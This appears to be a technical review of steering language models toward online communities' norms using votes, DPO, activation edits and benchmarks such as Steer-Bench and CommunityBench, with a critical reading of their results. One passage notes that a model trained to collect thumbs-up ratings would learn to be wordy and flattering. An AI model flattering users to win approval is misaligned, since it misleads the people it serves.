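# Steering language models with community feedback beyond English text: images, video, other languages and change over time

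## How a community's feedback reaches a language model

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further on people's judgements of its answers, usually treating those people as a single public. Community steering does not make that assumption. Here, a community is a group with shared norms whose members' feedback belongs together, such as a forum, a country sample or a pool of raters. Community feedback is any signal such a group gives about a model's outputs or about its own posts. Steering means changing the model's behaviour towards a target, in this case what the community favours, and steerability is how far the outputs actually move.

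Most early work used English text collected at one point in time. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on votes from 187 Reddit communities (subreddits) and discarded any post or comment that was not in English or that contained an image, a video or a link. The project still shows the whole route that feedback takes: someone records a signal, a rule combines it with other signals, developers use the result to steer the model, and someone measures whether the model's outputs changed.

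Feedback reaches three kinds of system in the same way. A language model takes text and returns text. A vision-language model also takes images or video, but still answers in text. An image generator takes a written description and returns a picture. One common type, the diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it step by step.

### Recording a signal

A member of r/AskHistorians, a forum where people are expected to give detailed answers with cited sources, upvotes a reply she approves of. She is helping to sort a discussion and isn't thinking about a language model. Her vote is implicit feedback, which is behaviour that has its own purpose but that researchers later interpret as a judgement. Likes, replies and posts that stay up on a forum are also implicit feedback. Explicit feedback comes from people who know they are judging, such as when they rate an answer, choose between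 two, or suggest a change.

Explicit feedback is easier to interpret than implicit feedback but much scarcer. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users ever give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In 40,000 sampled sessions with AI assistants, *UXBench* (2026) counts 65 explicit dislikes, compared with 10,337 cases of a user repeating a question and 4,773 of a user rephrasing one. Chang and colleagues also recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of 59 crowd workers as they read answers. With those traces, a classifier picked the preferred answer of two 64% of the time, compared with about 55% for models given only the text and 50% for guessing.

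Implicit signals are hard to interpret because they have several possible causes. A user may rephrase a question because the answer was bad, or because it prompted a better question. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that training on what users wrote back to a model improved answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones. Thumbs ratings are biased too. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chat system in production, users tend to skip the thumbs-up when a model asks a clarifying question and to give it at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. A model trained to collect thumbs-ups would therefore learn to be wordy and flattering. The developers kept the signal as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

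Early Reddit comments are visible for longer, so they collect more votes whatever their merit. To reduce this distortion, Kumar and colleagues compared two comments under the same question only if the later one had at least twice the votes.

### Combining the signals

Such a comparison is a preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a record of which was preferred. To turn many pairs into something a model can learn from, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

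$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to", so the left side is the probability that a person prefers response 1. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number for how good response $y$ is as an answer to $x$. It can't be observed directly, so training estimates it from people's choices. The logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If they are equal, it is 50%, and if response 1's reward is 0.85 higher, it is about 70%.

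The formula uses the same $r$ for everyone. Suppose 70 of 100 members of community A prefer response 1, and 30 of 100 in community B do.

| Votes counted | Prefer response 1 | Share | Estimated reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community A | 70 of 100 | 70% | +0.85 |
| Community B | 30 of 100 | 30% | −0.85 |
| Both, pooled | 100 of 200 | 50% | 0 |

Within each community, the votes show a clear preference, but the two preferences are opposite, so the pooled votes look just like those of 200 people who do not care. A proof in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses this symmetry to show that a dataset of opposed preferences can have exactly the same distribution as one of indifferent preferences. Later training cannot separate the two groups using that one comparison. More data of the same kind may not help either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that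 a mixed crowd's choices between two responses do not identify the different tastes within it, and that doing so takes rankings of three or more. The simple remedy is to store the community's name with each vote.

An exact tie is a special case. If A had sent 300 voters with the same tastes, the pooled share would be 240 of 400, or 60%, and the model would learn a weakened version of A's preference and apply it to B as well. For more than two responses, *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that when differences between people are hidden, Bradley-Terry training combines their preferences by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rule favours answers that nearly everyone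 finds acceptable over distinctive ones that some people love and others reject. The rule is defensible, but developers who think of disagreement as noise are using it without having deliberately chosen it. One alternative is bridging, which rewards content that people who usually disagree with each other both rate as helpful.

Conditioning on the community reduces the problem but does not remove it. Thirty members of A preferred the other response, and a model steered to A will mostly not reflect their preference. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume members of each subreddit share the same tastes, because Reddit publishes vote totals and not individual votes.

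### Steering the model

Developers have three ways to steer a model. The easiest is to put a description of the community, or a set of sample questions and answers, into the prompt. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of contrasting subreddits, supplies twelve such samples with each test question. This method does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and its effect lasts only as long as the text is in the prompt.

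Further training changes the weights. In its simplest form the model practises on answers that the community liked. To use the rejected answers as well, developers long needed two stages: they fitted a separate reward model to the preference pairs, then trained the language model by reinforcement learning to score well on it without straying too far from where it began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. For any given reward, there is an exact expression for the language model that best balances high scores against staying close to the original. Turned around, that expression gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss for Direct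 Preference Optimization (DPO), the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\Big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

$D$ is the collection of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. In each pair, $y_w$ is the preferred response to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable weights $\theta$, gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability from a frozen copy made before this training began. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is above 1 if training has made the response more likely and below 1 if it has made it less likely. A larger value of the positive number $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. As before,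 $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order.

To condition this on a community, Kumar and colleagues only added the subreddit's name before the prompt. In the example above, with $\beta$ at 0.5, the loss on A's votes is lowest when the odds of response 1 against response 2 are about 5.4 times what they were in the frozen copy. On B's votes, the loss is lowest when the frozen copy's odds are divided by the same factor, and on the pooled votes, it is lowest when the odds are unchanged.

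The remaining method edits activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it produces an answer. Researchers run the model on contrasting texts, record the activations at one layer, and take the average difference between the two sides as a steering vector $v$. While the model is writing, they replace the activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength; the weights do not change. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) creates its contrasts by pairing the same dilemma with two opposite answers, without naming any country, so that the vector represents a value rather than a nationality. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) finds across 50 behaviours that the target trait grows with $\alpha$ up to a point and then declines. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via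 Persona Disagreement* (2026) tests one vector per country against a target with six attributes, and interprets the result as a sign that a single direction may be too coarse to represent a whole culture.

Prompting is hard to beat. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored several methods from 0 to 4 on how well a model expressed a target trait while staying fluent and on task. On one model, Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 3.1, the best activation method 2.56 and no steering 0.81. The gap was widest on narrow targets, such as using one particular word, where the plain averaged-difference vector scored only 0.07. This seems relevant to forums, whose norms include both a general tone and fixed rules about form, although the test targeted personality, sentiment and style and involved no community. Prompting can also be combined with other methods. In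 *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) steered models towards the values of individual survey respondents, and got the best results by adding DPO or activation edits to a prompt naming the two values most relevant to the question.

### Measuring the result

Ideally, community members would judge the answers, but Kumar and colleagues began with an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs. They used a judge because many of their questions were matters of opinion and had no reference answer. They gave GPT-4 the subreddit's name, the question and two answers, and asked which answer would get more upvotes there. GPT-4 picked the community-conditioned model's answer over that of a model with the same DPO training but no community names in 55% to 62% of cases, depending on the topic. When the researchers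 gave the community-conditioned model the name of a different, randomly chosen subreddit, its answers lost to those it wrote under the right name.

For the human evaluation, the researchers could not recruit enough members of every subreddit, so they hired annotators who resembled the members of eight of them. Of these annotators, 58% had used the forum in question at least occasionally. They preferred the conditioned model 46.5% of the time and the unconditioned model 37.1%, and the rest were ties. Agreement among them was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.36 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4 agreed with the majority of annotators in about 70% of cases. The human results were mixed on history forums, where GPT-4's judgments had shown the largest gain. All of the forums were large, public and in English, and GPT-4's training data presumably included a good deal of their text.

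### What changes outside English text

The medium affects the training step first. A vision-language model answers in text, so the DPO loss applies unchanged, and *SteerVLM* (2025) applies activation steering to these models too. But DPO needs the probability of each response, and a diffusion-based image generator has no practical way to compute the probability of a finished picture. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the usual substitute, Diffusion-DPO, which adds noise to both pictures in a preference pair and measures how well the model removes it. The loss falls when the model's improvement over its frozen copy at removing the noise is greater for the preferred picture than for the rejected one.

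Smaller communities also have fewer raters, which makes their feedback less reliable even before training starts. A 70% share has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points with 100 voters and about 28 points with ten, so a vote of seven to three could easily come from an evenly split community.

The formulas don't account for time. $D$ is a fixed collection, and a vote from years ago counts as much as one from last week. Kumar and colleagues used a copy of Reddit gathered in April 2023, the last licensed one open to the public, so they had no newer votes to add. Norm drift, a change over time in what a community approves of, makes such a collection outdated. Retraining on fresh feedback helps but creates a feedback loop, in which reactions to the model's outputs shape its later outputs.

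The LLM judge may also lack any knowledge of the community. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a test of five LLM judges across 25 languages, where the mean Fleiss' kappa was about 0.3 and agreement was even lower in languages with little training data. Researchers often fail to check how well a judge works in the languages they study. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual or low-resource work. Twenty-three compared the judge with human or reference answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. For example, one team built a judge of dialogue for five languages and tested it against people only in English. Eight papers made no such comparison, and three of those eight used judges for languages with few resources, where qualified human raters are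 also hardest to find.

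## Steer-Bench and the English-language starting point

Two projects built on English-language Reddit give a baseline for judging work in other languages and media. COMPO (2024) used votes to train a model, while Steer-Bench (2025) used discussions to write a test that works on any model.

### COMPO: training on votes

To offset the head start of early comments, Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs in which the later comment scored higher. They took this rule from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, an earlier collection of Reddit votes. This means the first comment in a thread can enter the data only as the rejected answer, however good it is. Bandwagon effects also remain, since readers may upvote a comment because others already have.

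The researchers used only direct replies to a post, took at most five pairs from any thread, and dropped pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other. That left 1.37 million training pairs. Just over half came from forums on gender and sexuality, and about 2% from history forums.

Before training the main model, they tested whether a subreddit's name helps predict its votes by training reward models, with and without the name, to pick the preferred comment of each pair. Without the name, the models were right 63.3% to 66.1% of the time, depending on the domain. The name added at most 1.2 percentage points, on gender forums, and only 0.1 on science forums. Either related forums mostly reward the same things, or the question usually reveals the forum. There is some evidence for the second explanation, since the community-conditioned model had a smaller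 advantage on questions whose subreddit a classifier could guess confidently. This effect was statistically significant but small.

For the main experiment, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. Fine-tuning on well-liked answers with the subreddit's name attached did little. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred this conditioned model to an unconditioned one, trained without names, in 50% to 55% of cases. DPO, which also uses rejected answers, produced clearer gains. On r/Conservative, human annotators preferred the conditioned model 50.6% of the time and the unconditioned one 27.6%. The researchers suggest that naming the community helps groups that are weakly represented in the base model, but this is tentative because there were only about 30 questions per forum. Fluency may also explain part of the overall human preference, since annotators flagged 18.8% of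 the unconditioned model's answers as gibberish, compared with 14.2% of the conditioned model's.

### How Steer-Bench produces its questions

Kumar's win rates compare versions of one model. They don't tell a developer how well some other model adapts to communities, which is what Chen and colleagues wanted to measure. For that they needed questions with known answers for many communities, and they produced them in four steps:

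1. They chose 30 pairs of subreddits that discuss the same subject from different positions, such as r/Parenting and r/childfree, in 19 domains. They collected posts and comments from 2024, partly to limit overlap with text that the models had seen in training.
2. They pooled each pair's text and ran a topic model, a program that groups documents by subject. They kept up to 20 topics per pair, and only those to which both communities had contributed at least 200 comments. This gave 347 topics.
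3. For each topic, they drew 50 comments from each community, replaced the subreddit names with "r/A" and "r/B", and gave the comments to GPT-4o with an instruction not to use background knowledge. In a single reply, GPT-4o wrote three open questions with a short answer from each community, to serve as demonstrations. It also wrote two multiple-choice questions and marked the option each community would choose.
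4. They repeated this four times per topic with different comments, and discarded questions whose answers were ambiguous or invalid, such as "not discussed".

Steer-Bench's total of 5,552 multiple-choice questions counts each question once for each community in a pair, so there are at most 2,776 different questions (347 topics, four rounds per topic, two questions per round). The counts for the individual pairs add up to 5,441, probably because they leave out the discarded items.

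GPT-4o's answers are silver labels, meaning benchmark answers that a model produced and people checked only in part. Four volunteers familiar with Reddit did the checking by matching the demonstrations to communities and answering a sample of the multiple-choice questions. The researchers dropped each volunteer's responses on subreddits that the volunteer did not know. Agreement among the four was 0.712 on Fleiss' kappa. The researchers combined the volunteers' answers by a vote that gave half weight to anyone who was only "maybe" familiar with the subreddits. Agreement between that vote and GPT-4o was 0.815 on Cohen's kappa, a similar chance-corrected measure for two sets of labels.

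### What the models scored

Each model answered the questions under five conditions: with no steering, with twelve demonstrations on other topics, with the subreddit's name alone, with twelve demonstrations on the same topic, and with both the same-topic demonstrations and the name. The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of the 13 models.

| Model | No steering | Other topics | Name only | Same topic | Same topic and name |
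|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.9 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53.2 | 57.3 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.5 | 58.5 | 60.9 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.3 | 53.6 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 52.9 | 32.3 | 56.3 | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.1 | 31.9 | 33.0 | 34.0 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.6 | 26.1 | 31.4 | 30.6 | 31.1 |

Every question has four options, so blind guessing gives 25%, but this is a poor baseline for steering. An unsteered model sees the same question whichever community the answer is meant for. If the two communities' answers differ, it can't be right for both, so its expected average on such questions is at most 50%. Eight of the 13 models scored above 50% without steering. The highest score, 54.9%, implies that roughly a tenth or more of the questions have the same correct answer for both communities,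 and these questions can't show whether a model has moved from one community's view to the other's.

A better baseline is the same model's unsteered score. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) also measures steerability relative to a model's baseline behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B had the top score on Steer-Bench, but it gained 9.7 points over its unsteered score, while Qwen2.5-32B gained 11.3.

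The comparison with people is harder to interpret. According to the abstract by Chen and colleagues, human experts reach 81% accuracy and the best models about 65%. The main text doesn't report a matching human accuracy, and the nearest figure is the kappa of 0.815. The annotators had an easier task than the models because their form offered only two of the four options. Kappa also corrects for chance agreement, so 0.815 would mean raw agreement of about 91% if the two options were equally common. Correcting the best model's 64.6% for chance in the same way gives about 0.53. This suggests that people do better, but a fair comparison would give people and models the same options.

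Chen and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's low scores to its mostly non-English training data, but the format of its answers seems at least as likely a cause. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell 20 points when the prompt included demonstrations on other topics, a drop that a lack of knowledge about Reddit wouldn't explain.

A few of the published numbers also conflict. Mistral-7B scores 64.2% overall with same-topic demonstrations, but none of its 19 domain scores under that condition is above 63.0%. Llama-3.1-8B scores 43.2% overall, although its lowest domain score is 47.9%. The printed prompts may also be mislabelled. The prompt labelled as having only demonstrations includes the subreddit's name, while the one labelled as having demonstrations and the name leaves it out. If the labels are swapped, so are the last two columns of the table. Those columns differ little for most models, so the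 broad result still holds.

The largest reported gap between models is on abortion, where Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.2% and Llama-3.2-3B 28.1%. Chen and colleagues conclude that controversial subjects require more understanding of context. But the domain has only 32 items, so the scores correspond to 26 and 9 correct answers, and sampling error alone is about 14 percentage points either way for the higher score. Llama-3.2-3B also did badly in every other domain. The 32 items come from just two topics, and the topic model's keywords for one of them are "your, it, to, this, with, weeks, feel, just, will, know". Diet and religion, with 158 and 505 items, give better evidence that clearly opposed communities are easier to imitate. The best models scored above 70% on both but below 60% on music, which also has few items (48).

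Prompting also beat fine-tuning for most of the five models tested both ways. Qwen2.5-14B scored 60.7% with demonstrations in the prompt and 56.5% after fine-tuning on them. Llama-3.2-3B was an exception, scoring 34.0% with prompting and 37.7% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning used only 200 to 500 demonstrations per community, spread over many topics, whereas the prompt supplied twelve on the relevant topic. The fine-tuning data also contained only answers to imitate and no rejected ones. Kumar and colleagues had found that this form of training performed poorly even with far more data, so the result is weak evidence about DPO.

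### When GPT-4o writes both the examples and the answers

GPT-4o wrote the demonstrations and the test questions in the same replies, based on the same comments. For any question, three of the twelve same-topic demonstrations were written alongside it. One item from the human check comes from a discussion of why some women would rather meet a bear than a man in a forest. In a demonstration, one community's reason is that they feel safer from malicious intent. The multiple-choice question asks what comparison people often make between bears and men, and the options include "danger level" and "sexual violence". A model could answer correctly by using the hint in the demonstration, without knowing anything about r/Feminism or r/MensRights.

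A high score therefore means that a model's answers match GPT-4o's reading of 50 comments from each side. The human check suggests that this reading is often accurate, but it gives only one answer per community, so a minority view within the community counts as an error.

The name-only condition helps separate knowledge of a community from hints in the demonstrations, because the question is the only part of the prompt that GPT-4o wrote. Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.8 points from the name and another 3.9 from the demonstrations, so more than half of its improvement came from what it already knew about the subreddits. The remaining gain could be real learning about the community or copying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with the name alone.

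Using GPT-4o may also favour related models. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that benchmarks written by a language model systematically favour that model. In machine translation, the main test, the bias was strong enough for each model to rank itself first. Both the test inputs and the scoring contributed to the bias, and explicit instructions to vary the inputs did not remove it. *Silencer* (2025) reports the same kind of bias in generated tests of mathematical reasoning and language understanding.

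GPT-4o was not among the 13 models tested on Steer-Bench, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini was. With same-topic demonstrations, GPT-4o-mini had the best score in seven of the 19 domains, ahead of much larger models. This could be because the benchmark is biased towards the GPT-4o family or because GPT-4o-mini is a good small model. To find out which, a different company's model would need to write a second set of questions from the same comments. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias.

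### Later benchmarks that take answers from votes

The published Steer-Bench results only cover models up to early 2025, so the 65% figure applies to that generation. Two later benchmarks test a few newer models and take the correct answers from votes instead of from GPT-4o.

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) contains 12,149 test items from 6,919 communities. In the task closest to Steer-Bench, a model receives a community profile, a post and about four real comments, and must choose the comment that the community preferred. Reddit publishes only a comment's net score, so Lin and Wei estimated each comment's upvotes and downvotes using the post's overall upvote ratio. The best of 17 models scored 40.3%, and GPT-4o scored 38.6%. Llama-3.3-70B, the top scorer on Steer-Bench, scored 34.3%.

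DeepSeek-V3 ranked first, although it had scored close to chance on Steer-Bench. The two teams may have used different versions of it, but a general weakness with English-speaking communities now seems unlikely to explain its earlier result.

Steer-Bench and CommunityBench build their answer options differently, so the lower scores don't show that models got worse at imitating communities. GPT-4o writes Steer-Bench's options to separate two opposed groups. CommunityBench's options are comments that people posted, and votes on them depend on timing and luck as well as on norms. Unlike Kumar's procedure, CommunityBench's doesn't adjust for when someone posted a comment. It is unclear how much of the shortfall is noise that no model could predict.

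CommunityBench also shows that a model can recognise a community without knowing what it approves of. In another task, models had to identify a community from a post, its comments and the distribution of votes. GPT-4o was right 84.3% of the time. When Lin and Wei removed the votes, it kept 92% of that accuracy, so it was mostly relying on subject matter and wording. A Steer-Bench model given the name r/vegan could similarly do well by drawing on a general idea of vegans.

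In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion to Chen and colleagues about prompting. They collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits and tested how well models could tell those in the top 5% by score from those in the bottom 70%. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model ranks a random high-scoring comment above a random low-scoring one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best prompted model, GPT-4o, scored 0.62 when given the community's description and the comment being replied to. Gemma-3-4B, a far smaller model, reached 0.71 after fine-tuning with the same context. ModernBERT, which classifies text rather than writing it, reached 0.74 when trained separately for each community. GPT-5-mini, the newest model tested and one designed to reason before answering, scored only 0.53 to 0.57 across the prompting methods.

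Differences in the amount of data and in the task probably account for much of the reversal. VASTU has up to 4,000 labelled training comments per community, at least eight times as many examples as Steer-Bench had for fine-tuning, and its prompts contained at most three examples. Steer-Bench mostly tests whether a model knows what a community thinks, which a few sentences can convey. VASTU tests whether a model can identify the comments a community's members enjoy or respect, and basic prompting missed over 80% of them. Goyal and colleagues read through GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it marked down short jokes, swearing and references that only regulars would understand. It also overrated authoritative-sounding comments on expert forums such as r/AskHistorians.

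VASTU is limited because all of its comments date from 2016 and 2017 and it does not correct their scores for posting time. Training a separate ModernBERT for each community gave an AUROC of 0.74, only slightly above the 0.73 from one model trained on all 15. Like the small gain from subreddit names in Kumar's reward models, this suggests that much of what predicts votes is common to many forums. A benchmark of contrasting pairs selects questions on which communities differ, so it probably makes them seem more different than they are in ordinary conversation.

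### What images, other languages and time would require

Chen and colleagues call for future versions with multimodal content, multilingual communities and dynamic feedback. Each would change a different part of the pipeline.

**Images and video.** Steer-Bench treats every post and comment as a separate text document. On a photography or woodworking forum, a comment such as "the left edge ruins it" can't be understood without the picture. The pipeline would have to keep each comment with its image and find topics from both. GPT-4o, or whichever model writes the questions, would have to interpret the images as well as the comments, so its interpretation of the images could also replace the community's. The researchers would also need to run the test without the images, much as Lin and Wei removed the votes, to check that models can't answer from the text alone. For video, the pipeline would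 also have to find the moment each comment refers to. An image generator can't take a multiple-choice test, so someone would have to compare its pictures.

**Other languages.** Each topic needs at least 200 comments to supply four rounds of 50 without using any comment twice. Many topics fall short even in English. The r/carnivore and r/vegetarian pair had 44,210 comments and produced only three shared topics. A small-language forum with a few thousand comments a year might produce none. The method also needs two opposed communities that write in the same language, because otherwise a difference in their answers may come from translation. The human check would need people who know both the language and the forum, and GPT-4o's reading of the comments may be less reliable in the languages where such people are hardest to find. Lin and Wei's results add to the concern, because accuracy fell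 in communities with fewer subscribers even on Reddit.

Steer-Bench treats one year of posts as a single moment. Measuring norm drift would require rerunning the pipeline at intervals with dated questions and the same version of the question-writing model, because a change in that model could look like a change in the community. CommunityBench covers December 2020 to September 2025, but Lin and Wei pool the data and do not test whether a model steered with older posts can predict newer votes. Even that test would only track what people wrote for each other. To study a feedback loop, researchers would have to show a model's answers to the community, collect the reactions, update the model and repeat. A fixed set of multiple-choice questions cannot capture those reactions.

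## Learning from what a community accepts, in English and Russian

Kumar and colleagues could train on votes because Reddit shows a score for every comment. Many communities keep no such record, and asking members to rate sample answers takes time and money. In a support group for people with eating disorders, rating distressing answers may also harm the raters. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, tried to do without ratings. They observe that communities ignore, vote down or remove replies that don't fit, and keep engaging with those that do. If the surviving replies resemble each other, a new reply that resembles them is probably acceptable too. Acceptance density measures how closely the new reply resembles them.

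### Turning accepted replies into preference pairs

The method needs an encoder, a program that converts each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings close together. Gerard and Volkova embed each accepted reply and its context, which is the post or conversation it answered. For a new context, they find the 150 closest stored contexts and collect their accepted replies. This limits the comparison to replies made in similar contexts, since the jokes people enjoy under a holiday photo are a poor guide to answering a request for help.

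They then score each candidate reply with a kernel density estimate:

$$\log p(x \mid h, c) = \log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in B(h)} \exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert x - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\Big) + \text{constant}$$

Here $c$ is the community, $h$ is the new context, and $x$ is the candidate's embedding. $B(h)$ is the set of $k = 150$ nearest contexts, and $x_j$ is the embedding of the accepted reply to context $j$. Each term in the sum, called a kernel, is 1 when the candidate and the accepted reply have the same embedding and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how quickly the kernel falls, and Gerard and Volkova set $\sigma$ from the median distance between embeddings. The constant is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

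This invented example uses three accepted replies instead of 150 and sets $\sigma$ to 1. Someone on a cooking forum asks whether to sear a steak before roasting it. The accepted replies to similar questions all repeat the popular but false belief that searing seals in the juices.

| Candidate reply | Distances to the accepted replies | Kernel values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, sear it first to lock in the juices" | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 0.88, 0.61, 0.32 | 0.60 |
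| "Sear it for flavour, but it won't keep the juices in" | 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | 0.32, 0.14, 0.04 | 0.17 |
| "Steak is a cut of beef" | 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 | 0.01, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.005 |

Any two candidates form a preference pair, with the denser one preferred, and DPO trains the model on these pairs. Pairing the first candidate with the third teaches the model to answer the question, but pairing it with the second teaches the model the myth.

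The score measures how typical a reply is. Every accepted reply counts equally, so one with two upvotes has as much influence as one with two thousand. An unusual reply scores low even if members would have loved it.

### Checking density against Reddit votes

To test whether density predicts what people prefer, Gerard and Volkova used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the same Reddit votes that gave Kumar and colleagues their rule about timing. They embedded all the training comments without looking at the votes. For pairs of unseen comments on the same post, they then checked whether the denser comment was the one Reddit users preferred, a test on which guessing would score 0.50. They also tested a global version, which compares every candidate with the same 1,000 random comments, and a reward model that Stanford had trained on the votes.

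| Subreddit | Global density | Local density | Reward model trained on votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhistorians | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| r/askhr | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| r/asksciencefiction | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| r/asksocialscience | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| r/changemyview | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| r/askbaking | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| r/askculinary | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Local density did better than global density on all seven forums, and on r/askhistorians it came within two points of the reward model. The published margins of error, 1 to 4 points for local density, look too narrow for the smaller forums. With 188 test pairs, r/asksocialscience should have a margin of about 7 points, but the paper reports 1. The paper also lists r/legaladvice and r/explainlikeimfive in its description of the experiment but reports no results for them.

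Gerard and Volkova's numbers show that comments typical of a forum tend to get more votes than less typical ones. This is a narrower finding than the name "acceptance density" suggests, because the test didn't measure whether density separates accepted comments from rejected ones. According to Stanford's description of the dataset, it includes only comments that at least one other user had upvoted, so both comments in every pair had met with some approval. The reference pool also included the losing comments.

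One of their baselines copied the majority label of the 150 nearest contexts and scored between 0.49 and 0.58. They interpret this as a sign that finding similar questions is not enough, but it is weak evidence for that, because Stanford randomised which comment in each pair came first. The labels of neighbouring pairs therefore carry no information about a new one, and a baseline of this kind should score about 0.50 however similar the questions are.

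Density was more accurate when the vote was more lopsided. Across all seven forums, the rank correlation between accuracy and the strength of agreement was 0.48, where 1 would mean they always rise together. It reached 0.90 on r/asksciencefiction. The paper's table shows a statistically significant correlation on four forums, although the caption says five. Gerard and Volkova argue that a fixed bias in their estimate would not produce this pattern. That rules out a bias unrelated to votes, but an estimate that measured only a simple trait voters mildly favour, such as length or staying on topic, would produce it too. Close votes are partly noise, so anything that predicts votes at all will predict the lopsided ones better. Stanford recommends reporting accuracy at different vote ratios for the same reason.

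The most encouraging result for small communities is that density reached 95% of its best accuracy with 50 unlabelled pairs on r/askhr, though it needed 1,450 on r/askhistorians. Fifty pairs contain too few contexts to choose 150 neighbours from, so the method probably worked almost like global density on r/askhr, which would fit the small gap between the two versions there.

Gerard and Volkova then used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open model from 2023, on pairs ranked by density. They report that it recovered a "substantial fraction" of the accuracy of the same model trained on the real votes. The fraction is the density-trained model's accuracy divided by the vote-trained model's, which is a generous measure because guessing already gets half the pairs right. For example, if the density-trained model scored 55% and the vote-trained model 65%, the first would have recovered 85% of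 the accuracy but only a third of the improvement over guessing. Repeating the density training with four other models of up to 8 billion parameters changed the accuracy by less than one point.

### Eating-disorder groups and Russian-language forums

Gerard and Volkova next applied the method where they had no preference labels. Working with clinicians and with approval from an ethics board, they collected posts about eating disorders from Reddit (9.2 million), specialised forums (1.6 million) and Twitter (about 43,000). For Russian, they took 8.34 million posts from VKontakte (VK), a social network similar to Facebook, in communities that document and discuss an ongoing conflict.

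The signals of acceptance differed by platform. On Reddit they were upvotes and the depth of the discussion below a comment; on the forums, replies and continued threads; on Twitter, replies and retweets; and on VK, likes and reposts. Some of these signals are weaker than others, since people on Twitter, for example, often reply to a post because they object to it.

Three LLM judges (GPT-5-nano, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash) compared the density-trained model with the untrained base model, the base model with community examples in its prompt, and a model fine-tuned on the community's posts in the ordinary way. Each judge gave three verdicts per comparison, with the order of the answers shuffled. The table shows how often the density-trained model won, in percent.

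| Community | Against the base model | Against examples in the prompt | Against plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4 | 65.8 | 53.8 |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1 | 66.3 | 56.9 |
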